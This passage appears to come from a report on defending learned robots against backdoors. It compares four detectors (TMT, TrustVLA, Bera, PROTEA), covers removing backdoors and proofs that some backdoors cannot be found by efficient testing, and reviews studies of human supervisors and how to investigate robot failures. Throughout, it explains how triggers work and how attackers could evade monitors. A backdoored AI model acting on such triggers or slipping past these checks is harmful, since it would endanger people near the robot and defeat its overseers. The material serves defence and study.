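*TMT* compares the detector with ten other methods and describes the comparison as post-hoc, meaning that the researchers did not fix the whole analysis in advance. If they made any choices after seeing how the methods performed, the figures could be too favourable to TMT. A test on new backdoors, with every setting fixed beforehand, would show whether they are.

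Some of the rival methods may also have had unsuitable thresholds. For redirected goals, STRIP's scores usually separated good runs from bad ones (AUROC 0.94), but it caught only 4% of the bad runs because its threshold was too high for the new tasks. Most of the rival methods were designed for other purposes, such as checking image classifiers, and TMT's developers adapted them.

TMT gave similar results for redirected goals on two other VLA models. It caught 87.67% of them on π0.5 and 83.33% on VLA-Adapter, with false alarm rates below 1%. The researchers call these results preliminary. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about TMT and tried to evade it.

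### TrustVLA looks for unusually even uncertainty

TrustVLA measures how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image. In a normal scene, this varies from place to place. Fu and colleagues found that a trigger made it nearly the same everywhere. They calculate the uncertainty of a token from the evidence E, a total of the network's internal scores for its V possible outputs:

uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

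Suppose two tokens have evidence of 2V and 8V. Their uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.10, a difference of 0.15. If a trigger multiplies the evidence for both by ten, the uncertainties fall to about 0.045 and 0.012, and the difference shrinks to 0.033. TrustVLA combines this kind of flattening with other signs from several layers, and raises an alarm if the total is higher than in good runs.

TrustVLA then searches for the trigger by picking out small areas of the image that get more attention in the later layers than in the network as a whole, and covering them one at a time. If covering an area brings the score back to normal, it fills in that area to match its surroundings and lets the robot continue. If no area passes this test, it switches to a safe mode.

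In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 with INFUSE's. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 good runs with each. On a real arm, where the trigger was a purple block, it restored many of the tasks but not all:

| Task | Backdoored policy, no trigger | With trigger | With trigger and TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
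| Stack blocks on a plate | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The strawberry results also show that a backdoor can make a policy worse at its ordinary work. Before the researchers added the backdoor, the policy completed the strawberry task in 26 of 30 runs.

TrustVLA did much worse on other backdoors. *TMT* tested it on new tasks, where it again caught every run with BadVLA's trigger. With the redirected goal, it flagged 18% of triggered runs and 51% of good ones, so a flagged run was probably fine. It caught 0.4% of runs with the single harmful action. These figures come from a rival team's own adaptation of TrustVLA, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain. Fu and colleagues claim only to detect visual triggers that occupy a small area, and DropVLA also needs a word in the instruction.

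TrustVLA caught all 50 triggered runs in each of two tests against a simple form of evasion, in which BadVLA was trained to keep the policy's internal activity close to normal. The TrustVLA paper accepts that a more capable attacker might evade detection.

### Bera rebuilds the suspicious part of the image

Bera removes the trigger from the image before the policy acts on it. Li and colleagues found that attention in the early layers of a network with a backdoor was much the same with or without a trigger. In later layers, attention shifted to the trigger and away from the object the robot needed.

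Bera compares the image's tokens with tokens from successful runs and marks the unusual ones. It then keeps only the marked tokens that also receive strong attention in the later layers. Another network, trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, replaces the corresponding areas of the image, and the unchanged policy receives the repaired image.

Tests of Bera on real robots used two VLA models and four tasks, such as grasping a can and shaking hands. The trigger, a checkerboard pattern covering 10% of the camera's view, caused the harmful action in 90% to 97% of trials without a defence and in 3% to 13% with Bera. Bera reduced the success rate in trials without the trigger by at most about 3 percentage points.

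Stopping the harmful action doesn't always mean the robot completes its task. With one of the two models, the robot completed its task in an average of 74% of triggered trials. In most of the remaining triggered trials, it apparently neither carried out the attack nor completed the task.

A red bottle cap was harder for Bera to remove than the checkerboard because it looked like it belonged in the scene. This is a serious weakness, since an attacker would have good reason to choose an ordinary object. An operator should keep the original images and a record of every repair, because Bera could otherwise remove the only evidence that somebody had planted a backdoor.

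### PROTEA checks the plan before the robot acts

Some robots use a language model to write a plan, which other software carries out step by step. Because the plan is readable, people and programs can check it for harm without access to the model's internal activity. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses a second, trusted language model as a judge.

PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. For each step, the judge receives the proposed action, the current state of the remaining objects and the steps so far. If the judge classifies the action as harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise, the language model updates the description and moves on to the next step. Tracking the objects matters because steps that each look harmless can cause harm together. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is normally fine,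 but it is harmful if the robot has just put somebody's medicine in the box.

The researchers took 750 harmless household plans and created dangerous versions by inserting steps such as pouring detergent into a glass and emptying the glass into a coffee maker. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge read the whole plan once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

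| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: detection rate | Step by step: precision | Step by step: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, checking each step caused more false alarms and caught almost no additional attacks. The judges flagged a robot as suspicious for merely walking towards a bin, and classified throwing away clean towels as an attack when it was only wasteful. The step-by-step check considerably helped three other models, which had caught between 51% and 79% of harmful plans in a single reading. All six models are old as of late 2026, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison with a current one.

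The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves, so the results don't show how well PROTEA would detect plans from a planner with a real backdoor. The judge looks for harm and, in the published method, doesn't receive the original instruction, so it might pass a plan that sends a parcel to the wrong address. PROTEA also checks only the written plan. If the plan is "pick up the cup" and the backdoor is in the policy that moves the arm, every step will look safe.

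### Choosing between the four defences

The choice depends on where the backdoor might be and what the operator can inspect.

| Defence | What it examines | Access it needs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Input tokens and how they change between layers | The policy's internal activity | Raises an alarm |
| TrustVLA | Uncertainty across the image | The policy's internal activity | Covers the trigger or switches to a safe mode |
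| Bera | Unusual image areas that attract attention | The policy's image tokens and attention | Rebuilds part of the image |
| PROTEA | The written plan | The plan, a description of the room and a trusted language model | Stops the robot |

If the policy runs on the maker's server, the operator may be able to use only PROTEA, and only if the robot produces a written plan. The other three methods could run on the server, but the operator would have to trust the maker to check its own model.

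Yang's trigger is difficult for defences that repair images because it consists of the robot's past actions, so there is nothing in the image to cover. In simulation, the attack worked almost every time. None of the four defences was tested on this kind of trigger. PROTEA's judge receives the robot's past actions, so it might detect that the next action is harmful, even without identifying what caused it.

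### Removing a backdoor

Once an operator knows what the trigger is, further training may remove the backdoor. *TMT* describes a method called self-distillation, which uses two copies of the policy. The teacher copy stays fixed, while the student copy learns to act as the teacher does when no trigger is present.

They run two simulated scenes that are identical except that one contains the trigger. The teacher sees only the scene without it, and its actions control the robot in both, so the scenes stay matched. For each pair of images, training reduces this error:

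error = (student's action without trigger − teacher's action without trigger)² + (student's action with trigger − teacher's action without trigger)²

The first term preserves the student's ordinary skills. The second teaches it to ignore the trigger.

| Backdoor | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
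| Task failure | 0% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Redirected goal | 0.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Single harmful action | 0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

These preliminary results are impressive, but the method needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, which an operator who has never seen the trigger can't make. Alarms from a monitor could help by showing what was in view each time, but someone would still have to work out which object or word was the trigger. Matched scenes are also much easier to produce in simulation than on a real robot.

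Removing one trigger does not rule out others. The student also copies whatever the teacher does when the trigger is absent, including any unintended strategies. The student is a new policy, so the operator has to test it before using it.

Methods that don't require knowledge of the trigger have worked less well. Fu and colleagues tried compressing the images and adding noise to them, but BadVLA's trigger still caused every run to fail. A method that reset some of the network's parameters did almost nothing against BadVLA. Against INFUSE, it restored the success rate to 77% on one group of tasks but to only 1% on another.

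### Some backdoors cannot be found by efficient testing

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if the time it takes doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets anyone who has it get a loan approved by changing a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can test the program on as many ordinary applications as it likes and find nothing wrong.

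The first proof uses digital signatures, like those that protect software updates. The altered program checks whether the small details of its input contain a valid signature. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester without the private key has practically no chance of finding even one input for which the two programs differ. The method works for any model, but the proof assumes that the tester can only try inputs and see the outputs. Someone who examined the program might notice the signature check.

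The second proof is more surprising because the tester can examine everything, including the parameters and the training data. The attacker uses the agreed data and follows the agreed training method, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that training starts from. No efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, assuming that particular mathematical problems cannot be solved quickly.

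### What this means for monitoring a robot

The proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so they don't show that every backdoor in a robot policy is undetectable. TMT and TrustVLA do detect some. The version in which the tester can see everything covers networks far simpler than a VLA model. The signature version applies more widely, but its trigger depends on exact values in the input. A sticker seen through a camera probably couldn't supply those values reliably, because lighting and sensor noise would change them. Somebody who could alter the digital image or the text of an instruction might be able to.

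Recognising a trigger at runtime is also easier than finding it in testing, because the monitor only has to detect it when an attacker uses it, while a tester has to search countless possible inputs. Once the trigger is used, the robot may also do something visible, such as moving a knife towards a person, which a limit on speed or position could stop. The proofs neither rule out nor guarantee this kind of detection. An attacker could try to evade it by choosing an action that looks harmless and keeping the network's internal activity normal.

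### Where the policy came from

If testing can't rule out a backdoor, it matters who trained the policy and how. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. In a robot, the backdoor could come from the original model, the data used to adapt it or the company that did the training, and a valid signature on the model file doesn't rule this out.

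The trainer could provide a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed method. Because an attacker could plant a backdoor through the starting numbers alone, the customer would have to supply those numbers or check that they were truly random. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training does. The proof helps only if the customer already knows which method and data to use and is paying only for computing power. Most robot companies that buy a model are also paying for expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

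They also considered two ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to train the model a little more, but they showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. The other is to add random noise to each input, which can destroy a delicate trigger. Adding noise works only if the customer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a stronger trigger, and the noise needed to destroy that trigger might make the model useless.

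An operator can ask the supplier for a list of every model and dataset that went into the policy, and refuse data from people it can't identify. It can also get the judge for a system like PROTEA from a different supplier than the planner, since two models from the same source could share a backdoor. If someone finds a backdoor, the operator can use the list to see which other robots have a policy built from the same model or data.

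## How well do human supervisors notice that a machine has been manipulated?

People are fairly good at spotting manipulation when they are warned where to look and have independent evidence to compare. Without a warning, they often miss it or mistake it for a glitch. Most of the evidence comes from drones, aircraft cockpits and household devices, none of them robots that learn.

### Comparing a drone's camera view with a map

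False GPS signals can send a drone off course while the operator's map still shows it on its planned route. The drone's camera still shows where it really is, so an operator can compare the picture with the map. Researchers at Duke University tested how well people do this.

Thirty-six people supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Their main job was to send the drones to targets, count road intersections in the camera picture and avoid hazard zones. They also received warnings that a particular drone might be under attack, six in the easier session and nine in the harder one, and had to decide each time whether to send the drone home or dismiss the warning. Seven of the 15 warnings were false. In the real attacks, the drone had turned at least 30° off course.

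Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and dismissed 84% of the false warnings. In 65% of sessions they judged more than 80% of the warnings correctly, making at most one mistake. Twelve of the 36 participants, a third, lost at least one drone through a wrong judgement. The researchers give this as 17% of participants, but that figure matches 12 out of the 72 sessions.

*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) reports which features the operators compared. They used road patterns in 59% of checks and were wrong in 15% of those. They were wrong in 20% of checks that used terrain, such as a coastline, and 19% of those that used landmarks. These differences are small enough to be chance. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) analysed the order of operators' actions and found two dominant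 strategies, with no significant difference in correct detection. Having a distinctive feature to compare may matter more than what kind of feature it is.

Going from three drones to six did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the checks, but total damage from hazard zones rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulation's scale. Having twice as many drones explains only part of the increase, because damage per drone also rose by almost two-thirds. An employer who measured only how well staff handled warnings would miss this increase in damage.

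The experiment tested judgement but not vigilance (the ability to stay alert for rare events), because nobody had to notice an attack without a warning.

### Choosing when to ask for a check

An attacker can change a drone's course so gradually that an automatic residual test never raises an alarm. Elfar and colleagues therefore developed a way to schedule human checks in advance. Timing matters because a check works only if the drone's true location looks different from its reported one, so it may fail if both are wheat fields.

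People first rated how similar 100 pairs of places looked. A program learned to predict these ratings from the terrain, roads and landmarks, and used the ratings to estimate how likely an operator was to judge a given pair correctly.

The method then treats the flight as a game between the drone and an attacker on a map of 10 by 10 squares. If the drone tries to move north, for example, the attacker can let it or push it north-east or north-west. The drone has to plan several moves without knowing which pushes will happen. A computer works out where the drone could end up and searches for the route and checking time that give the best chance of avoiding hazards and checking successfully.

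In the example mission, the further the drone flew without a check, the less likely the next check was to be correct. Checking after six moves was a good compromise because it lengthened the route less than checking slightly earlier or later. The method could guarantee some chance of reaching the target under the worst possible attack only with more than four checks.

Elfar and colleagues also tested whether the method's routes make checks easier. They showed people a picture of the target and two pictures of places where an attacked drone might really be, one for the shortest route and one for the method's safer route. People with enough time tended to find the place from the safer route easier to distinguish from the target. People under time pressure showed no clear preference, and said they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one.

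The test used pictures rather than complete missions. The method also ignores workload and skill, and it assumes that repeated checks don't affect accuracy, which is doubtful over a long shift. The idea would still be useful for a hospital robot, whose supervisor could confirm its position beside a numbered door instead of halfway down a featureless corridor.

### Airline pilots under attack

Pilots have much more training than the Duke participants, and a cockpit gives them several instruments to compare. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues asked 30 qualified Airbus pilots to fly a simulator while false signals affected one system per flight. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not what would happen or when.

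In one flight, false landing guidance led the aircraft along a path 107 metres too high. Twenty-six pilots abandoned their first landing attempt, and the other four landed by eye. The pilots could check the guidance against the heights on their charts, the coloured lights beside the runway and the view outside. Even so, those who abandoned the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown. Several pilots said bad weather would have made the problem harder to handle.

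All but one of the 26 said they would not trust the guidance on a second attempt. Nine switched to satellite navigation instead, eight kept only the left-right part of the guidance, six landed by eye and three used other methods.

In another flight, a false alarm warned pilots shortly before landing that they were about to hit the ground. Twenty pilots climbed away and ten landed anyway. When the alarm sounded again on the second attempt, only one of the 20 climbed away again. Twelve pilots eventually switched the alarm off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight. Ignoring the alarm was reasonable in good weather over flat ground, but could be fatal among mountains in fog.

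The attack that worried pilots most used signals from nonexistent aircraft, which made the collision-avoidance system instruct pilots to climb or descend. Pilots followed an average of 4.5 instructions before setting the system to show traffic without giving instructions. Twenty-six pilots turned the system down, including 11 who eventually switched it off. Three others suspected that the traffic was false but kept following the instructions because they thought turning the system down was riskier.

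The system was still working and could have warned the crew about a real aircraft. An attacker can get a crew to switch off a safety system by making it give repeated false alarms. An attacker could do the same with a robot's runtime monitor, especially if it already raises many false alarms.

Real crews might behave somewhat differently, since they have a second pilot and don't expect an attack. But for each scenario, at least 27 of the 30 pilots said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft.

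### Attacks on household devices

Huijts, Haans and colleagues (2023), in *User experiences with simulated cyber-physical attacks on smart home IoT*, studied people who did not expect an attack. The researchers gave internet-connected devices to 16 households (31 residents) in the Netherlands and the UK. After several weeks, they began to interfere with the devices remotely, switching a lamp and a photo frame on and off, moving a camera's shutter, making a speaker play the radio and altering the weights recorded by a set of scales.

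Many of these attacks went unnoticed. Almost nobody noticed the shutter moving, although the camera was the device people worried about most. Some attacks happened while the room was empty, and others failed because a device had lost its connection, so the study doesn't give a reliable detection rate.

When residents did notice something odd, they usually blamed a bug, the Wi-Fi, themselves or somebody they lived with. One woman thought her boyfriend had left the speaker on. Two households considered that an outsider might be responsible, but thought a fault more likely. Two others wondered whether the researchers were doing something. The attacks did not lower anyone's opinion of the devices.

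These explanations were sensible, because the devices also went wrong without any interference. The speaker often misheard commands, for example.

The researchers then told residents that there had been simulated attacks, without describing them, and repeated the attacks. Residents noticed more of them but also mistook ordinary faults for attacks. Some decided that a device had been hacked if it acted without a command and was faulty if it ignored one. This rule suited the experiment because the researchers never blocked a command, but a real intruder could. Some attacks followed a Morse code pattern, which nobody recognised.

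### Suspicion is different from skill

Huijts and colleagues explain these results with signal detection theory, which separates a person's readiness to call something an attack from their ability to tell attacks from harmless events. Telling residents about the attacks made them readier to suspect one but did not make them good at recognising one. The usual measure of ability is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

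Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The Duke operators recognized 78% of real attacks and mistook 16% of false warnings for attacks, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. With more suspicion but the same skill, they could have caught 90% of attacks but would have misjudged 31% of false warnings. Better evidence or training could raise the detection rate without increasing these mistakes.

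### What carries over to learned robots

None of the machines in these three experiments was a learning robot. Ordinary planning software chose the drones' routes, the cockpit systems followed fixed rules, and the household devices responded to commands. Comparing a camera view with a map should work just as well for detecting false position readings in a learning robot. Robot supervisors would probably also lose patience with false alarms, as the pilots did.

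A sense of what is normal may help supervisors of learned robots less than it helps pilots. Pilots know how an aircraft should approach a runway, but a learned robot can do something new that is acceptable, like the single-armed robot that found its own way to put a shirt in a bag. Supervisors of such robots may find it even harder than the residents did to recognise a suspicious event.

Checking the robot's position also doesn't reveal a backdoor. When a hidden trigger makes an arm pick up a knife instead of a carrot, the arm's sensors still report its position correctly. The supervisor has to compare what the robot is doing with the instruction it received.

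### Robots that ask for help

Recent experiments have tested when a robot should call its supervisor, although they concern ordinary failures, not attacks. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as it explored an area. They also had to check photographs of objects it had found. Conventional software planned Spot's movements.

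Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot sent no alerts requesting help. In another, it sent an alert if it barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned program determined when to send alerts. Its training included predicting whether the robot could make progress alone and whether a person's help would be useful.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
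|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts interrupted people less and helped the robot explore more. People's ratings of trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three sessions.

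Participants said the alerts were most useful while they were busy with the photographs. Otherwise, they mostly looked for signs such as the robot stopping or going back over the same ground. A manipulated robot that walked smoothly to the wrong place would be unlikely to worry them or trigger an alert.

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran several learning robots in parallel and used an automatic failure detector to call a person only when a robot needed help. They report that over several rounds of work and retraining on four real tasks, the success rate rose more than fourfold and the need for human help fell by more than half, compared with earlier methods that learn from human corrections.

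This makes better use of the supervisor's time, but nobody may be watching when the detector misses something. If a detector flagged 90% of manipulated runs and a supervisor recognised 78% of those, the recognition rate in the Duke experiment, together they would catch about 70%.

### Can one person supervise many robots?

One person cannot continuously watch dozens of robots, and some large fleets don't rely on this. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for its 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an assistant works. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told US senator Ed Markey that its staff had never driven the cars remotely.

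Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, how often their remote staff intervene and how long the connection to a car is delayed. In March, the office reported that safety practices varied widely and criticised the companies for lacking transparency. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether a company has enough remote staff.

How many robots one person can supervise depends mainly on how often the robots need attention. In the Spot experiment, the robot took an average of 11 seconds to get going again after a learned alert. If each alert had occupied the supervisor for all 11 seconds, one robot would have taken up about 20% of a session, so one person could have supervised at most five. With the fixed rules, one robot would have taken up 40%, so the limit would have been two. A robot that needs one two-minute check in an eight-hour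 shift takes up 0.4% of the supervisor's time.

The objection therefore holds for constant watching but is weaker against occasional, well-chosen checks. It is serious again if an attack affects the whole fleet, because every robot may need attention at once. If each check took a minute, the last of 43 cars would wait 43 minutes. Robots need a safe way to stop without waiting for a person, and the supervisor needs a way to stop a whole group at once. An attacker could also set off many false alerts to distract the supervisor from the one robot that has been manipulated.

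### Giving supervisors a task they can do

A specific question is easier to answer than "does anything look wrong?" A supervisor could compare a robot's reported position with a live picture and answer whether the robot is outside room 214. For a robot arm, the supervisor could compare the instruction with the video and answer whether the arm is holding the right object.

In the Duke experiment, the drone's video was assumed to be genuine. If an intruder might have falsified it, supervisors should use video from a separate camera, like the ceiling camera in the warehouse example.

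As with any monitor, false warnings also need to be rare. If only one warning in 100 were real and the Duke operators kept the same error rates, fewer than 5% of the warnings they judged to be attacks would actually be attacks.

Practice may help, although none of these studies measured how much. Twenty-eight of the 30 pilots said simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable, though being interviewed by the experimenter may have encouraged polite answers. Some also warned that bad training could teach pilots to ignore or distrust their instruments. Supervisors should therefore practise on recordings of real failures mixed with simulated attacks and good runs, and learn the correct answer after each one.

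An employer can also slip harmless test cases into ordinary work and count how many a supervisor catches. Thirty cases would give only a rough estimate. If the supervisor caught 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from 63% to 90%.

Supervisors can act before they identify an attack. Some of the pilots who abandoned their landings had not worked out what was wrong with the guidance, but climbing away gave them time to choose another way to land.

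## After an alarm, how can an attack be told from a fault or a learned habit?

An investigator can narrow down the cause by finding whether the sensor readings, the policy, the motor commands or the movement went wrong first. A changed policy file is strong evidence of an attack, and a failure that ends when somebody replaces a worn part was probably a fault. Telling a learned habit (an unintended strategy from training) apart from a backdoor is much harder if somebody planted the backdoor before the maker signed the policy, because both are then part of the approved file.

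### The steps of an investigation

Suppose the cup-washing robot described earlier closes its gripper on air, and a monitor then raises an alarm. The order of the investigation steps matters because some destroy evidence needed for others.

The operator first brings the robot to a safe state and disconnects it from the network, so an intruder can no longer control it or delete anything. The computer should stay on if that is safe, because an intruder's program may exist only in working memory and would be lost if the power were cut. If pressing the stop button did not stop the robot, the cause is a fault or an intruder rather than a learned habit, because a well-designed stop circuit works whatever the policy does.

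Next, the operator copies the robot's memory and storage, and stops the recorder from overwriting old data. The operator stores a hash of the copy on another machine so that any later change to the copy can be detected. The operator also saves the building's video and any logs kept elsewhere, photographs the scene, keeps the cup and asks witnesses what they saw.

The investigator then hashes the copied software and policy on a separate machine, because a hacked robot could report false hashes. The investigator compares the hashes with the list of approved versions. Settings, prompts and stored memories need checking too. If the policy is an older approved version, an update may have failed, or an intruder may have installed the old version.

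The investigator then replays the recorded images, joint positions and instruction through a trusted copy of the policy, taken from an archive and not from the robot. If the copy's output would also send the arm to the empty spot, the policy did what it normally does with those inputs, and the investigator has to check whether the inputs were accurate. If the copy's output would send the arm to the cup, something altered the robot's policy or its output. If the robot's policy gave the right output but the arm moved differently, a motor may have slipped, or malicious software may have changed the commands on their way to the motors, as in the Raven II demonstration.

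Replay works only one decision at a time, because once the trusted copy chooses a different movement, the next recorded image no longer shows what the robot would have seen. An exact replay also needs the random numbers that the policy started from. Without them, the investigator can generate a few hundred plans and check whether the recorded one is typical of them.

The investigator can then recreate the situation at low speed, with nobody within reach, and change one thing at a time. Suppose the robot fails in all five runs with a certain sticker on the cup and in none of five without it. If the sticker made no difference, the chance that all five failures would occur in the runs with the sticker would be 1 in 252. Testing a second robot with the same policy also helps, because it shares any habit or backdoor in the policy but not the first robot's worn parts.

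A full hardware inspection comes last, because taking a gripper apart can remove the condition that caused the failure. The exception is a damaged battery, which needs immediate attention. A worn finger pad is weak evidence by itself, since many old grippers have one. Replacing the pad and repeating the run gives better evidence. An attack can also cause physical damage, as Stuxnet reportedly did.

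| Step | Result | Causes it supports | Causes it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the robot safe | It ignores the stop button | Fault, tampering | Learned habit, distribution shift |
| Preserve the records | The robot's log differs from a copy kept elsewhere | Tampering, or a storage or network fault | None |
| Verify software and policy | A file doesn't match | Tampering, or a failed update | Learned habit and distribution shift, but only weakly |
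| Verify software and policy | Every file matches | None in particular | Tampering with the stored files |
| Replay the inputs | The trusted copy makes the same mistake | Learned habit, distribution shift, backdoor, or false readings from a fault or an attack | Changes made to the policy on this robot |
| Replay the inputs | The trusted copy acts correctly | Tampering, software fault | Learned habit, distribution shift |
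| Replay the inputs | The policy's output was right, but the arm moved wrongly | Mechanical fault, altered commands | Learned habit, distribution shift |
| Change one thing | The failure depends on an irrelevant object | Learned habit, backdoor | Mechanical fault |
| Change one thing | The failure happens only in unfamiliar conditions | Distribution shift | Mechanical fault |
| Change one thing | A second robot with the same policy works properly | Fault in the first robot, or tampering with it | Learned habit, distribution shift, backdoor |
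| Inspect the hardware | Replacing a part ends the failure | Mechanical fault | Learned habit, backdoor |
| Inspect the hardware | Somebody has attached an unknown device | Tampering | None |

Few of these results rule out a cause completely, and two causes can combine. For example, a failing camera cable may produce images unlike any in the training data, so the fault creates a distribution shift.

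### How much a changed file proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh each result:

odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result if there was an attack ÷ probability if there wasn't)

Take an invented company where 90% of confirmed failures come from faults, 9% from learned habits and 1% from attacks. The example leaves out distribution shift for simplicity. Half of all attacks change the policy file. Without an attack, one file in 1,000 fails to match for an innocent reason, such as an interrupted update. A mismatch is therefore 500 times likelier under an attack. For 100,000 failures, the company can expect these results:

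| Cause | File doesn't match | File matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 89,910 | 90,000 |
| Learned habit | 9 | 8,991 | 9,000 |
| Attack | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 599 | 99,401 | 100,000 |

If the file doesn't match, the probability of an attack rises from 1% to 500 in 599, or about 83%. If it matches, the probability falls to 500 in 99,401, or about 0.5%. A match only halves the odds of an attack, because half of the attacks don't change the file, whereas a mismatch multiplies the odds by 500.

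The 83% depends heavily on how carefully the company manages updates. If careless updates leave one file in 50 with an innocent mismatch, a mismatch is only 25 times as likely with an attack as without one, and the probability of an attack falls to 20%. An accurate list of approved versions therefore makes the check much more informative. The starting odds matter just as much. If only one failure in 1,000 came from an attack, the mismatch in the original example would raise the probability of an attack to 33%, which is still high enough to keep the robot off the network until somebody explains the mismatch.

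The investigator can update the probabilities again with the next result. Suppose the file matches and the trusted copy makes the same mistake as the robot. Suppose also that, among cases where the file matches, the copy repeats the mistake in 20% of faults (mostly bad sensors), 95% of learned habits and 50% of attacks. The probability of a fault then falls from 90% to 67%, while a learned habit rises from 9% to 32% and an attack from 0.5% to 0.9%. The percentages have to be limited to cases where the file matches, because using figures for all attacks would count the same evidence twice.

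### Why a match doesn't clear the policy

A policy poisoned before the maker approved it has the correct hash. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attacks in the example were of this kind. All 50 policies would match, apart from the rare innocent mismatch. They make up 50 of the 100,000 failures before the check and 50 of the remaining 99,401 after a match, which is 0.05% both times. A match therefore makes other attacks less likely, but not this kind.

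Replay doesn't help much either, because the trusted copy and any second robot from the same fleet contain the same backdoor and make the same mistake. A policy trained from a different model and different data would be a better comparison, since it probably wouldn't have the backdoor. But it might not have an innocent habit either, so a difference between the two policies wouldn't show which of the two caused the behaviour.

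The training data may show whether a behaviour was planted or learned by accident. Influence functions can sometimes identify the demonstrations behind a behaviour, and the investigator can then check who supplied them. If the company's own staff recorded most of their horizontal pulls against a white wall, the cause is probably an accident. If an unknown contributor supplied a few dozen runs that pair a rare object with a dangerous movement, the behaviour was probably planted deliberately. This method can't trace a backdoor planted through the random numbers that training starts from.

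The operator can act before settling the question. In both cases, every robot with that policy has the same problem, and the operator should stop using the policy for any task where the behaviour could cause harm. The answer matters more when deciding whether to accept another policy from the same supplier.

### What a robot has to record

An investigator can do most of this only if the robot was already keeping the right records.

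| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Images, sensor readings and the instruction, exactly as the policy received them | Replaying the run |
| The policy's planned actions and the random numbers it started from | Comparing its decisions with those of a trusted copy |
| Motor commands and measured joint positions | Telling a bad decision from a failed movement |
| Hashes of the policy, software, settings and prompts, with the time of every change | Identifying the version in control |
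| Connections and outside commands, with the account that sent them | Finding an intruder |
| Stops, takeovers, corrections and repairs by people | Not blaming the policy for something a person did |

The recorded times have to be accurate. If a robot makes two decisions a second and its clocks differ by half a second, an investigator will match every image with the wrong decision.

### The ethical black box

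Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need these records to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that accountability depends on knowing this. They also argued that robots are unlikely to win public trust without this transparency. That claim is harder to support, because people in the experiments described earlier often trusted robots they knew almost nothing about.

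*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists data to record, including camera images, sound, accelerometer readings, touches on the robot's screen, motor commands, joint positions and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) sets out a draft open standard for such records, which covers near misses as well as accidents. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends recording the human operator's behaviour alongside the system's, with the time and place.

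Winfield started programming such a recorder in 2021. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2*, published that year, he described it as conceptually very simple because it only logs data. Choosing which data to log is harder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that if a robot has an "ethical governor", a separate component that reasons about whether an action is acceptable, a record of the governor's internal states would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

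A learned policy usually has no such component. A recorder could save the network's internal activity, but nobody can read most of those numbers as reasons. Saving the exact inputs is more useful, because an investigator can then rerun the decision and change one thing at a time. The compressed images suggested in *Robot Accident Investigation* are good enough for a person to watch, but compression alters the pixels, which could change what the policy does in a replay or erase a trigger that depends on exact pixel values.

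### Witnesses and mock accidents

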